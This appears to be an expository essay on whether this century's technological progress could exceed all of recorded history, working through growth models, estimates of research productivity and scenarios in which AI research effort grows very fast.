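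This is very likely how he did it, because the same method reproduces another of his figures. Kurzweil wrote that the world would see a century of progress in 25 calendar years, and 20 plus 40 plus half of 80 is 100. The method exaggerates somewhat because it applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. A smooth curve gives about 14,800 years. Long Now's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of his talks, gives the claim as changes equivalent to the *last* 20,000 years. That is a far weaker claim, because people spent more than half of those years hunting and gathering.

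The computer scientist Edward Felten thought the claim plausible until he did the arithmetic. In *How Much Progress?*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he calculated that it implies growth of about 7% a year, which doubles progress every ten years. If progress had always doubled that fast, the world would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. He concluded that this "just can't be right".

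Kurzweil has a partial defence. He thinks the doubling itself has sped up, so he never claimed that progress had always doubled every decade. He estimated that the whole 20th century's progress equalled about 25 years at the 2001 rate. If the rate doubled during the century's last decade, that decade contributed about seven of the 25, or under a third of the century's progress. That is still a lot to credit to the 1990s, but it is much less absurd than half of all progress since the Stone Age.

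The same objection applies to DeLong's index, over a longer period. The index has doubled since about 1991, so it has risen as much since then as in all of human history before. But few historians of science would say that the advances since 1991, such as the World Wide Web, the human genome sequence and modern AI, equal all the earlier ones, which include calculus, the germ theory of disease, evolution, quantum mechanics and the computer.

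The mismatch arises because DeLong measures the economic value of ideas in use, which depends on the size of the economy that uses them. An invention that raises income by 10% adds $90 where people earn $900 and $1,200 where they earn $12,000. The same improvement therefore counts about thirteen times as much today as it did in 3000 BC, even if it took no more thought. Passing the easier threshold in 2033 would reflect this larger economy, and would be weak evidence that people had learned more in 33 years than in the previous five thousand.

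Proportional growth avoids this, since a 10% improvement counts the same in any age. On that scale, the years since 1991 account for one of about 8.4 doublings since 3000 BC. This measure may even undercount early progress. DeLong accepts that smaller changes in technology had larger effects on society before 1500, and when he divides history into ages, he treats a rise of about 40% before that date as equal to a doubling afterwards. Counted that way, recorded history up to 2000 holds about ten steps instead of 7.7 doublings, and matching them in a century would take growth of about 7.3% a year.

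That is almost exactly the rate Felten found in Kurzweil's claim. A stock that doubles every decade grows 1,024-fold in a century, which exceeds the 200-fold threshold. If Kurzweil's forecast came true, this century's progress would exceed that of all recorded history on either way of counting.

### Has growth been accelerating all along?

Passing the proportional threshold would take growth about three times faster than today's. Growth rose by a larger factor around 1870, when the growth rate of DeLong's index went from 0.33% a year to 2.1%. Several researchers have looked for a pattern in such jumps that might show whether to expect another.

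Kremer's 1993 paper gives the standard explanation for accelerating growth. Anyone can use an invention without using it up, and each person has some small chance of making one, so a larger population should come up with more. In his simplest model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and technology sets how many people the land can feed. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself. A world with twice as many people grows at twice the percentage rate, so growth is super-exponential.

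In Kremer's data, population generally grew faster as it got larger for thousands of years. It grew by 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, when there were about 5 million people, by 0.25% in the 16th century, when there were 425 million, and by 0.8% around 1900, when there were 1.6 billion. Kremer also found that, among societies that had no contact with each other, those that started with more people had faster technological change. The pattern broke down after population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth has fallen since then because richer parents have fewer children.

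This break may explain why progress has been steady for so long. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out that, if new ideas get harder to find, constant growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth speeds up only if extra output leads to extra people, which no longer happens in rich countries. This is consistent with DeLong's index, which grew by about 1.8% a year between 1870 and 1930 and by about 2.3% a year in both of the 45-year periods that followed.

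In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve to total world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He explains the acceleration with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and makes one unit of output. Reinvestment doubles every input over a generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation there is four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

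His full model adds random shocks, so events like the Black Death can disrupt growth for centuries. Most of the historical data fall close to the middle of the range it predicts. But when the model is projected forward, output becomes infinite, at a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. Under the model, the chance that this never happens is only 1 in 10⁶⁹.

No economy can be infinite, and Roodman doesn't expect one. He takes the result as a sign that the model omits something important at high speed, such as the time people need to adopt inventions or the limits of natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He thinks that if the old pattern resumes, AI is the most likely cause.

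Roodman's curve is still useful for comparison. He estimates that world output was about $37 trillion in 2000. A 4,100-fold rise, as in the last row of the table above, would bring it to about $150 quadrillion. The curve passes that level, the proportional threshold, during 2046, a year or so before it breaks down.

Growth at all four data points since 1990 was lower than the model predicts, while growth in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Three such high results in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a real break with the past, and that no single smooth curve describes growth both before and after it. Roodman kept the median date of 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), but granted that someone who looked at today's economy in detail could reasonably expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year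 or less.

The economist Robin Hanson prefers to describe history as a series of such breaks. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fits world output with three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and he estimated that it would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. The average error of this fit was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best accelerating curve, which went to infinity in 2004.

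Each of Hanson's modes grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Another such transition would make output double every one to three weeks. This estimate, which Hanson called "remarkably precise", rests on only three earlier jumps, one of them from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. He also tried to date the next transition by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings as the earlier modes had. That gave 1976 or 1996, but no such transition happened in either year. His 6.3-year doubling time is an extrapolation too, because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when he wrote.

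The studies are also less independent than they look. DeLong took the population figures for his 1998 estimates from Kremer, and Hanson took his output figures from DeLong. Much of the older data goes back to a single atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had "not often" pulled their numbers out of the sky. They often inferred a region's population from how its economy seemed to be doing, so using their figures to measure economic growth is circular.

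Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found almost no evidence that growth was accelerating steadily before the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. A one-off jump explains the data at least as well as steady acceleration does. Karnofsky, whose argument for transformative AI draws on the accelerating pattern, replied in *A note on historical economic growth* that the data fit the pattern reasonably but ambiguously. Garfinkel's case seems stronger. The figures for ancient times are too poor to distinguish a smooth curve from a few sudden steps, and the good figures begin only when the biggest step was already under way.

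The historian Andrey Korotayev accepts the smooth curve and draws the opposite conclusion from it. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took a list of turning points that Kurzweil had used, running from the formation of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He found that a simple formula gives the rate at which they occur:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

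This comes to about one turning point every thousand years in AD 29 and one every hundred years around 1829, when 200 years remained. In 2029 the rate would be infinite. The physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a second list, which gives almost the same curve and a date of 2027.

The fit is extremely close, but it may reflect how people remember the past. Suppose someone picks events so that each lies half as far back as the one before. The wait for the next event is then always half the time left until the present, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the time left, which is nearly Korotayev's formula. Anyone who recalls recent history in more detail than ancient history will tend to produce such a list, and two people could do so independently. Korotayev himself objected to some of the events and dates in the lists, but the agreement between the two lists convinced him.

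Korotayev doesn't expect the rate to become infinite, because world population once followed a curve of the same shape and then left it. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to population and found, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population had left the curve by the early 1970s. Korotayev dates the turning point for both population and world output to about 1973, and he expects the overall pace of change to slow down in the long run.

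If he is right, the proportional threshold can't be reached this century, but the threshold by amount added very likely still would be. DeLong's index was already 27.1 in 2024 and needs to reach only 32.8. If growth fell by half, to about 1% a year, the index would get there in about 2043. Even growth of 0.25% a year, slower than during the Industrial Revolution, would be enough to get there by 2100.

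## How research effort turns into ideas and whether ideas are running out

Curves fitted to past growth can't show whether growth will speed up or slow down, because they leave out the research that produces it. Economists account for research with an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of existing ideas. They can use it to estimate how much research a century of faster growth would take, and what would happen if the number of researchers stopped growing.

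### The idea production function

Ideas differ from other inputs to the economy because people can reuse them without limit. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a factory that makes 100 cars a day. To make 200, the company can build a second factory with the same number of workers and machines, but it doesn't have to design the car again or reinvent the assembly line. If it also improves the design, it can more than double its output. The economist Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for building this property into the theory of economic growth.

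Kremer made the growth rate of technology proportional to population, and the simplest version of the theory makes it proportional to the number of researchers. This can't be right, because the number of researchers has risen many times over since the 1930s and growth hasn't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a version with two corrections:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, S is research effort and α is a constant that sets the scale.

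The power λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. Researchers who work at the same time sometimes find the same things, so doubling their number less than doubles the growth rate. With λ at 0.75, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as much growth, and a hundred times as many produce about 32 times as much. The value of λ is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention some evidence that it is above 0.5. They also mention an argument by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent duplication is a decline in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to go into research first, so each expansion brings in people who are somewhat less suited to it.

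The power β (beta) accounts for people finding the easy ideas first. With β at 2.4, doubling the stock of ideas cuts the growth that a given number of researchers can produce by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. A team that could add 1% a year to a stock of 100 would add only 0.19% a year to a stock of 200, which is about 0.38 units instead of 1. If β were 1, the team would keep adding one unit a year, and if β were between 0 and 1, it would add more units each year even though its percentage growth fell.

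For growth to stay constant, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. A quantity that grows at a small rate and is then raised to a power grows at roughly that power times the rate. So λ times the growth of research effort must equal β times the growth of ideas, which gives

steady growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

If research effort grows at 4% a year, technology grows at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as the normal rate. On these figures, each doubling of technology takes about nine times as much research effort as the last. Effort growing at 4% a year rises ninefold in about 56 years, the same time technology takes to double at 1.25% a year.

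A one-time increase in the number of researchers therefore speeds up growth only for a while. If the world doubled its research effort overnight and then went back to increasing it by 4% a year, technology would at first grow at 2.1% a year, but ideas would get harder to find more quickly and growth would drift back to 1.25%. Permanently faster growth in technology requires permanently faster growth in research effort. For useful ideas to multiply as much in a century as they did over all of recorded history, DeLong's index of them would have to grow at 5.5% a year. If technology had to grow that fast too, research effort would have to grow by about 18% a year, doubling roughly every four years.

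### How much harder ideas have become

The value of 2.4 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure whether research has become less productive. It divides the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields, by the number of researchers trying to raise it. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so $10 million counts as 100 researchers if the wage is $100,000. For the whole American economy, the output is total factor productivity and the spending is investment in intellectual property.

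Research effort across the whole economy has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. A researcher today therefore contributes less than a twentieth as much to growth as one did then. The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. From 1969 to 2009, yields of the main American crops rose by about 1.5% a year, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

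Drug companies increased their research effort ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Approvals per researcher fell elevenfold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving them down fivefold over the whole period.

The table uses figures from the online appendix to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2019), which tests whether the paper's results hold under a different estimate of wages. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the ordinary wage series could understate how much the wages of equally good researchers have risen. The appendix corrects for this by adding 1% a year to wage growth. It assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1. The last column shows how many times as much research effort is needed for the same percentage growth after the output doubles.

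| Field | Period | Change in research productivity a year | β | Effort needed after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.1 times |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yields (higher estimate of β) | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Cotton yields (lower estimate of β) | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |

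With the original wage series, β for the whole economy is 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. β is lower in the second case because some of the decline in research productivity is attributed to duplicated work, so less is attributed to ideas getting harder to find.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have a far lower β. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times in the period, while the economy's total factor productivity doubled only once or twice. Each doubling made chip research only slightly harder, but together they caused a large fall in research productivity. β therefore depends on how progress is measured. If engineers measured chips by usefulness instead of transistor count, they would probably count fewer doublings and find a higher β.

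### Are ideas or markets to blame?

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that research affects productivity gradually over a long period, and that knowledge can lose its value. They draw on agriculture, where the data are unusually good. If research takes twenty years to reach farmers and effort grows at 4% a year, comparing today's yields with today's researchers overstates the relevant effort by a factor of about 2.2. But that factor is the same every year, so a constant delay can't explain a steady decline in research productivity. The loss of value in existing knowledge is a better explanation. If pests adapt to resistant crops, scientists have to keep working just to maintain yields, and this work doesn't show up as growth.

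A more fundamental objection is that crop yields and total factor productivity depend on much besides ideas. A seed company might develop excellent new varieties that farmers never hear about or are afraid to try. Yields would then stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would wrongly count this as a fall in the scientists' productivity.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting patents. It found that American firms get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, a relationship that has stayed fairly steady for four decades. But firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, has declined. According to Asterisk, which describes an earlier version of the study, patents per dollar of research at the average firm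 have risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure of an increase.

To check whether patents have become more numerous but less important, Fort and colleagues looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Examples include the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food. Firms now produce about three times as many breakthroughs per dollar of research as they did in 1977. But the average patent raises a company's share price by less than it used to, so good inventions seem to earn less. Asterisk attributes this to less productive firms gaining market share from more productive ones, and to firms that fall behind now taking longer to catch up with the leaders. It isn't clear why these changes happened.

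These findings conflict less with Bloom and colleagues' than the titles suggest, because a patent count measures the amount added, while Bloom and colleagues measure proportional growth. Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 100 patents a year when 10,000 already exist, so the total grows by 1% a year. If 1,000 researchers still produce 100 a year when the total reaches 100,000, they are as good at inventing as before, but the total grows by only 0.1%. Growing by 1% a year would then take ten times as many researchers.

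This example has a β of 1, while the estimates for the whole economy are well above 2. If both sets of data are right, possible explanations for the difference are that markets are worse at spreading inventions, that the average patent describes a smaller advance, and that the productivity statistics miss much of what inventions achieve.

The economic historian Mokyr (2017) favours the last of these in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*. He argues that statisticians designed the usual measures of output for "a wheat-and-steel economy" and that these measures miss a growing share of progress in digital technology and services. He cites DeLong's half-joking calculation that an iPhone built with 1957 technology would cost $150 trillion and use 30 times as much electricity as the whole world does now.

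Mismeasurement is probably real, but it can't explain most of the decline. Research effort has risen twentyfold since the 1930s, so if mismeasurement explained the whole decline, true productivity growth would now be about twenty times as high as it was then, or well over 10% a year. Transistor counts and crop yields can also be measured without economic statistics. It seems likely that equal percentage gains have become harder to achieve in most fields, though perhaps not as quickly as a β of 2.4 implies. The evidence that each researcher adds fewer ideas is much weaker.

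### Have discoveries become less disruptive?

Another way to find out whether science is running low on big ideas is to look at what later researchers cite. Some papers make earlier work unnecessary, while others build on it. After James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists could cite them without citing the failed models that came before. A disruptiveness score uses this difference:

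score = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 20, the score is 0.4. A paper scores 1 if it completely replaces earlier work, and −1 if people always cite it together with earlier work.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) calculated disruptiveness scores for 45 million papers from six decades. They also scored 3.9 million patents, and based the scores on citations five years after publication, according to the University of Minnesota's *Science and technology are becoming less disruptive*. The average score fell substantially for both papers and patents. This fits the view that researchers increasingly make small additions to what they already know.

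Critics blame the data for much of the decline. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database can't show whether later papers also cite its references. If databases lack reference lists more often for older papers, the past will look more disruptive than it was. Vincent Holst and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2024 and attributed the reported decline to such entries.

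Longer reference lists cause a similar problem. An author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both a discovery and the work before it, even if the discovery made that work obsolete. If 30 of the 60 papers in the example also cited the earlier work out of courtesy, the score would fall from 0.4 to −0.2.

Park and colleagues tried to get around the weaknesses of citations by studying the words researchers use. They reasoned that a discovery that breaks with the past tends to need new vocabulary, so less disruption should mean less varied language. They found that language had become less varied in both papers and patents. This makes it harder to dismiss the whole result as an artifact of citation data, but vocabulary is only loosely related to a discovery's importance.

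Even if the decline is real, disruptive work isn't necessarily disappearing. The Science Media Centre Spain (2023) summarises the finding as a fall in the proportion of disruptive work, while the absolute amount stayed constant. If 100 out of 10,000 papers were highly disruptive in one year and 100 out of 100,000 in a later one, the share fell from 1% to 0.1%, but science moved in new directions just as often. This resembles the steady supply of first-rate discoveries that Rescher described. If the pattern continued, the 21st century would produce disruptive discoveries at about the late 20th-century rate, even with far more scientists.

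### The century without AI researchers

Without AI, research effort can't keep growing at 4% a year forever. World population grows at only about 1% a year, and that rate is falling. Research has grown faster than population because a growing share of people do it, but that share will surely stop rising long before it reaches 100%.

The table applies the idea production function to the period from 2027 to 2100, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. In every row, technology starts at 1 and initially grows at 1.25% a year. The rows differ only in how fast research effort grows.

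| Growth of research effort a year | Technology in 2100 | Growth of technology in 2100 | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.5 | 1.25% | Growth stays at 1.25% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 0.55% | Growth falls towards 0.31% |
| 0% | 1.6 | 0.39% | Growth falls towards zero, but technology has no upper limit |
| −1% | 1.5 | 0.27% | Technology never passes 2 |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where research effort shrinks by 1% a year. Effort never reaches zero, but the total amount of research still to come is finite. Since ideas also keep getting harder to find, all of that research wouldn't even double the level of technology. Charles Jones, who co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, has drawn attention to this possibility in his work on falling populations. Economists had usually assumed that population would grow or stay constant, but birth rates in many countries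 are now low enough for it to shrink.

The first row may still be the best guide to the next few decades. About ten million people do research, or roughly one person in 800. If population stayed at eight billion, research effort could grow by 4% a year for nearly 60 years before one person in 80 was a researcher. China has expanded its research workforce quickly, and poorer countries could do the same. The number of researchers in the OECD countries, China and Russia combined rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3% a year. But a tenfold expansion would probably bring in people with less aptitude for research, so effective effort would grow more slowly than the number of researchers.

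In all four cases, this century would very probably still add more to DeLong's index than all of recorded history before it, since that requires the index to rise only another 21% from its 2024 level. But even the first row's rise of about two and a half times is far below the more than hundredfold rise that the proportional threshold requires.

### The end of science

The idea production function assumes there are always more ideas to find. Some writers think the important ones may run out.

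People have long cited a speech by Albert Michelson as a warning against predicting the end of science. In Chicago in 1894, Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics, said that physicists had probably established most of the grand underlying principles of their subject. Physicists discovered X-rays the next year and radioactivity the year after that, and by 1905 Max Planck and Albert Einstein had begun to overturn those principles.

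The best-known modern prediction that major discoveries will run out comes from the science journalist John Horgan's 1996 book *The End of Science*. Horgan argued that scientists can make discoveries such as evolution, relativity and the structure of DNA only once, and that nothing of comparable importance may remain. He expected most future research to fill in details and the rest to become untestable speculation, as he thought parts of theoretical physics already had. John Maddox, a former editor of the journal *Nature*, argued the opposite in *What Remains to Be Discovered* (1998), citing open questions such as how life began and how the brain produces thought.

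Michelson's mistake is weaker evidence against Horgan than it looks. Explorers kept finding new lands for centuries, but anyone who said in 1750 that they had found nearly all the continents would have been right, even if many earlier geographers had said so too soon. Some subjects have a limited amount to find. Anatomists have named nearly every bone and muscle in the human body, and no amount of research will double the number.

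It is hard to tell whether a subject is exhausted or only needs a new tool. People in the West first used water power in the first century BC and improved it slowly for nearly two thousand years. Then, as Mokyr describes, engineers in the 18th century used better experiments and formal mathematics to improve the waterwheel rapidly. An observer in 1700 might reasonably have thought that it was already close to its final form. Mokyr portrays the world before the Industrial Revolution as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy", where inventors made progress mostly through luck, intuition and practice. Science then made invention easier in many fields at once.

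Mokyr concludes that there is no technological reason for growth to slow. He disagrees with the economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen, who think technology has lost much of its power to drive growth. The history of the waterwheel partly supports him, because a discovery in one field can make ideas easier to find in another, so β needn't stay constant. But there may not always be another such discovery, and the data since 1930 suggest that computers, gene sequencing and the internet haven't been enough to stop research productivity from falling.

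Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that, whatever discoveries remain, economic growth can't continue at its present rate for another 10,000 years, which is only about twice as long as recorded history. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

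The same reasoning applies even more strongly to research effort. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year from ten million, they would outnumber 10⁷⁰ atoms in about 3,700 years. If each doubling of technology takes nine times as much research, normal technological growth has to end well before the economy reaches Karnofsky's limit.

A better song or theorem needn't use more matter than a worse one, so it is hard to put an exact limit on the size of the economy. Even so, several present-day world economies per atom is hard to believe. Karnofsky's argument leaves open how growth would end. It could stop because a finite stock of ideas had run out, or its percentage rate could decline while people went on making discoveries for millions of years, which doesn't require the stock to be finite.

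### Ceilings on progress

Falling research productivity isn't evidence that the stock of ideas is finite either. Ord points out that the standard models treat diminishing returns the same way at every scale, so diminishing returns alone can never stop growth. With the values used above, doubling the level of technology takes a ninefold increase in research effort, whether from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. If there were a ceiling, β would keep rising as technology approached it. Economists have data on fewer than two doublings since 1930, too few to tell whether β is rising.

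Ord lists several ceilings that AI systems might reach as they improve themselves:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** The best possible use of the solar system's matter and energy still leaves out the galaxy's other 200 billion or so stars, and expansion to reach them would be slow.
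- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program on the same computer.
- **Training data.** People have never written down much of what they know how to do, so an AI system may have no way to learn it.
- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first AI could stall its improvement before it reaches any of the other limits.

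These limits on researchers don't directly limit knowledge. Human brains have changed very little since 3000 BC, yet people have learned an enormous amount by working for longer, in greater numbers and with better tools. A population of AI systems that had stopped getting smarter could likewise keep making discoveries. Several of the limits may also be temporary, since engineers could replace silicon chips or neural networks with something better.

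Suppose, however, that the stock of ideas has a ceiling of its own, K. Ord gives an equation, known as logistic growth, for a quantity that first grows exponentially and then levels off. In terms of the growth rate it is

growth rate of A = k × (1 − A/K)

When A is small, it grows at nearly the full rate k. At half the ceiling K, it grows at half that rate, and as it approaches K, it hardly grows. A therefore follows an S-shaped curve over time.

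On such a curve, the stock takes about 4.4/k years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If k is 2.1% a year, the recent growth rate of DeLong's index, people make 80% of all the discoveries they will ever make within about 210 years. If k is ten times as high, they make them within 21 years. A higher ceiling delays this period but doesn't lengthen it. At the faster rate, a ceiling a thousand times higher would make the 21 years start 33 years later.

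A finite stock of ideas could therefore make progress both brief and concentrated. Under exponential growth without a ceiling, most discoveries also come in the latest few doublings, but the next few doublings always produce more. With a ceiling, one short period can contain more discoveries than all the time before and after it. Progress may not follow a logistic curve, however, and if the last ideas are much harder to find than the rest, the final part of the curve could take far longer.

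The height of the ceiling determines whether this century can pass either threshold. To add more than all of recorded history did, this century has to more than double the 2000 stock of ideas, which is impossible if people already knew more than half of everything there is to discover. Exceeding history's proportional growth requires a ceiling more than 200 times the 2000 level, on DeLong's figures. If the ceiling were ten times that level, people could discover nine times as much as they had in all of history, but they couldn't match history's 200-fold rise.

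The limit on discovery surely differs between subjects. Geographers have already mapped the Earth's continents. Mathematicians will never run out of true statements to prove, but they might run out of interesting ones.

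## What a very large supply of AI researchers would add

The number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year. A company can add AI researchers by installing more chips or making each system cheaper to run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how fast this AI workforce could grow and how much progress it would produce.

### The growth of AI research effort

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of extra people working remotely who would contribute as much. They multiply two trends. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a system of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. A company that can run 1,000 copies of a system this year could therefore run 25,000 equally capable copies next year.

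If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, its growth rate of 2,400% would be 600 times the 4% rate for human research effort. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI research effort would double every two and a half months or so and human effort every 18 years. If 100,000 expert-level AI researchers existed today and their number grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's ten million human researchers in about 17 months and its eight billion people in about three and a half years.

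The tenfold figure rests mainly on prices. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. In late 2022, a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By early 2025, a million tokens from a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical reason. Better training lets a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, reach the same ability. Developers improve training more than tenfold a year by using 4.5 times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that each tenfold improvement in training makes a model about ten times cheaper to run. One study they cite, on a simple board game, found an even larger saving. But in their notes they also work through a result for language models in which halving the running cost takes a fourfold improvement in training. At that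 rate, a tenfold improvement would make models only about three times cheaper to run, and AI research effort would grow 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

These were early-2025 inputs, and later figures mostly support them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used for frontier training grows about fivefold a year, and found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year in November 2026. The world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's share of it grew even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, as newer chips are better suited to running agents.

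It is harder to say how fast the price of AI is falling, because the rate depends heavily on the task. In September 2026 David Roodman, whose model of world output appeared earlier, and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that the price was falling 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Other estimates run as high as 1,000-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

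The 2026 evidence seems to suggest that AI research effort grows between 8-fold and 30-fold a year. Even the low end is faster than the fivefold growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume in their conservative case. Multiplying the 13-fold fall in price by the 4.6-fold growth in capacity would give 60-fold, but this counts better chips twice, because they account for part of the fall in price.

### From research effort to years of progress

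MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much progress research effort produces using the idea production function described earlier, with exponents of 0.75 on research effort and 2.4 on the difficulty of finding new ideas. They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of progress into it.

The calculation assumes that progress becomes ten times as fast at once, which requires research effort to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly as usual, so effort has to grow by 40% a year, instead of 4%, to maintain that pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times (21.5 × 29). Solving the equation continuously gives about 90 years of progress for this path, close to the intended 100.

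That figure is too low if effort climbs steadily from its present level, because most of the extra researchers then arrive near the end of the decade and have little time to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that doubling effort every year, or raising it about a thousandfold over the decade, would be enough for a century of progress, but the continuous solution gives only 81 years. A full century requires effort to grow by 120% a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade.

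MacAskill and Moorhouse's two main scenarios go far beyond this. Both cover the ten years after AI research effort catches up with human research effort. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing because there isn't enough electricity, AI's improvements to AI don't set off a feedback loop, and other trends slow down. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year and ten-million-fold over the decade. They find that this raises the level of technology about 50-fold, which is more than 300 years of normal progress.

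Solving the same equation continuously gives a factor of 33, or about 280 years. The paper's answer probably comes from calculating in yearly steps and applying the year-end level of effort to the whole year, since that method gives a factor of 49. Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years seems to rest on the same shortcut. The correction doesn't undermine the paper's conclusion, because 280 years is still nearly three times the century to be explained.

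In the aggressive scenario, AI sets off a feedback loop in its own development, and research effort keeps growing 25-fold a year. The table gives the continuous solution for both scenarios and for slower growth.

| Growth of research effort a year | Rise in effort over the decade | Rise in technology | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (people only) | 1.5-fold | 1.1-fold | 10 |
| 2-fold | 1,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 81 |
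| 2.2-fold | 2,700-fold | 3.5-fold | 100 |
| 5-fold (conservative) | 10-million-fold | 33-fold | 280 |
| 25-fold (aggressive) | 100-trillion-fold | 3,750-fold | 660 |

The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times as much research effort as the conservative one but produces less than two and a half times as many years of progress. Because ideas get harder to find so quickly, each extra tenfold increase in effort adds only about 50 to 55 years. The forecast is therefore fairly robust to errors in the inputs. For example, if AI research effort grew 8-fold a year, the decade would still yield about 390 years of progress.

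Progress would also come unevenly. In the conservative scenario, the first three years produce roughly 21 years' worth of progress at the normal rate. By the end, technology is growing by about 65% a year, and each calendar year produces roughly as much progress as 40 normal years.

DeLong's index would have to rise about 110-fold between 2027 and 2100 for this century to match the proportional growth of all recorded history. The aggressive scenario would easily exceed that. The conservative scenario raises technology only 33-fold, but that could still be enough, since the index normally grows faster than technology, partly because it also counts population. At its usual rate, the index takes about 230 years to rise 110-fold, and the conservative scenario provides 280 years of progress. This comparison assumes that the index would keep its usual relation to technology, which is a big assumption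 because AI researchers wouldn't add to the human population.

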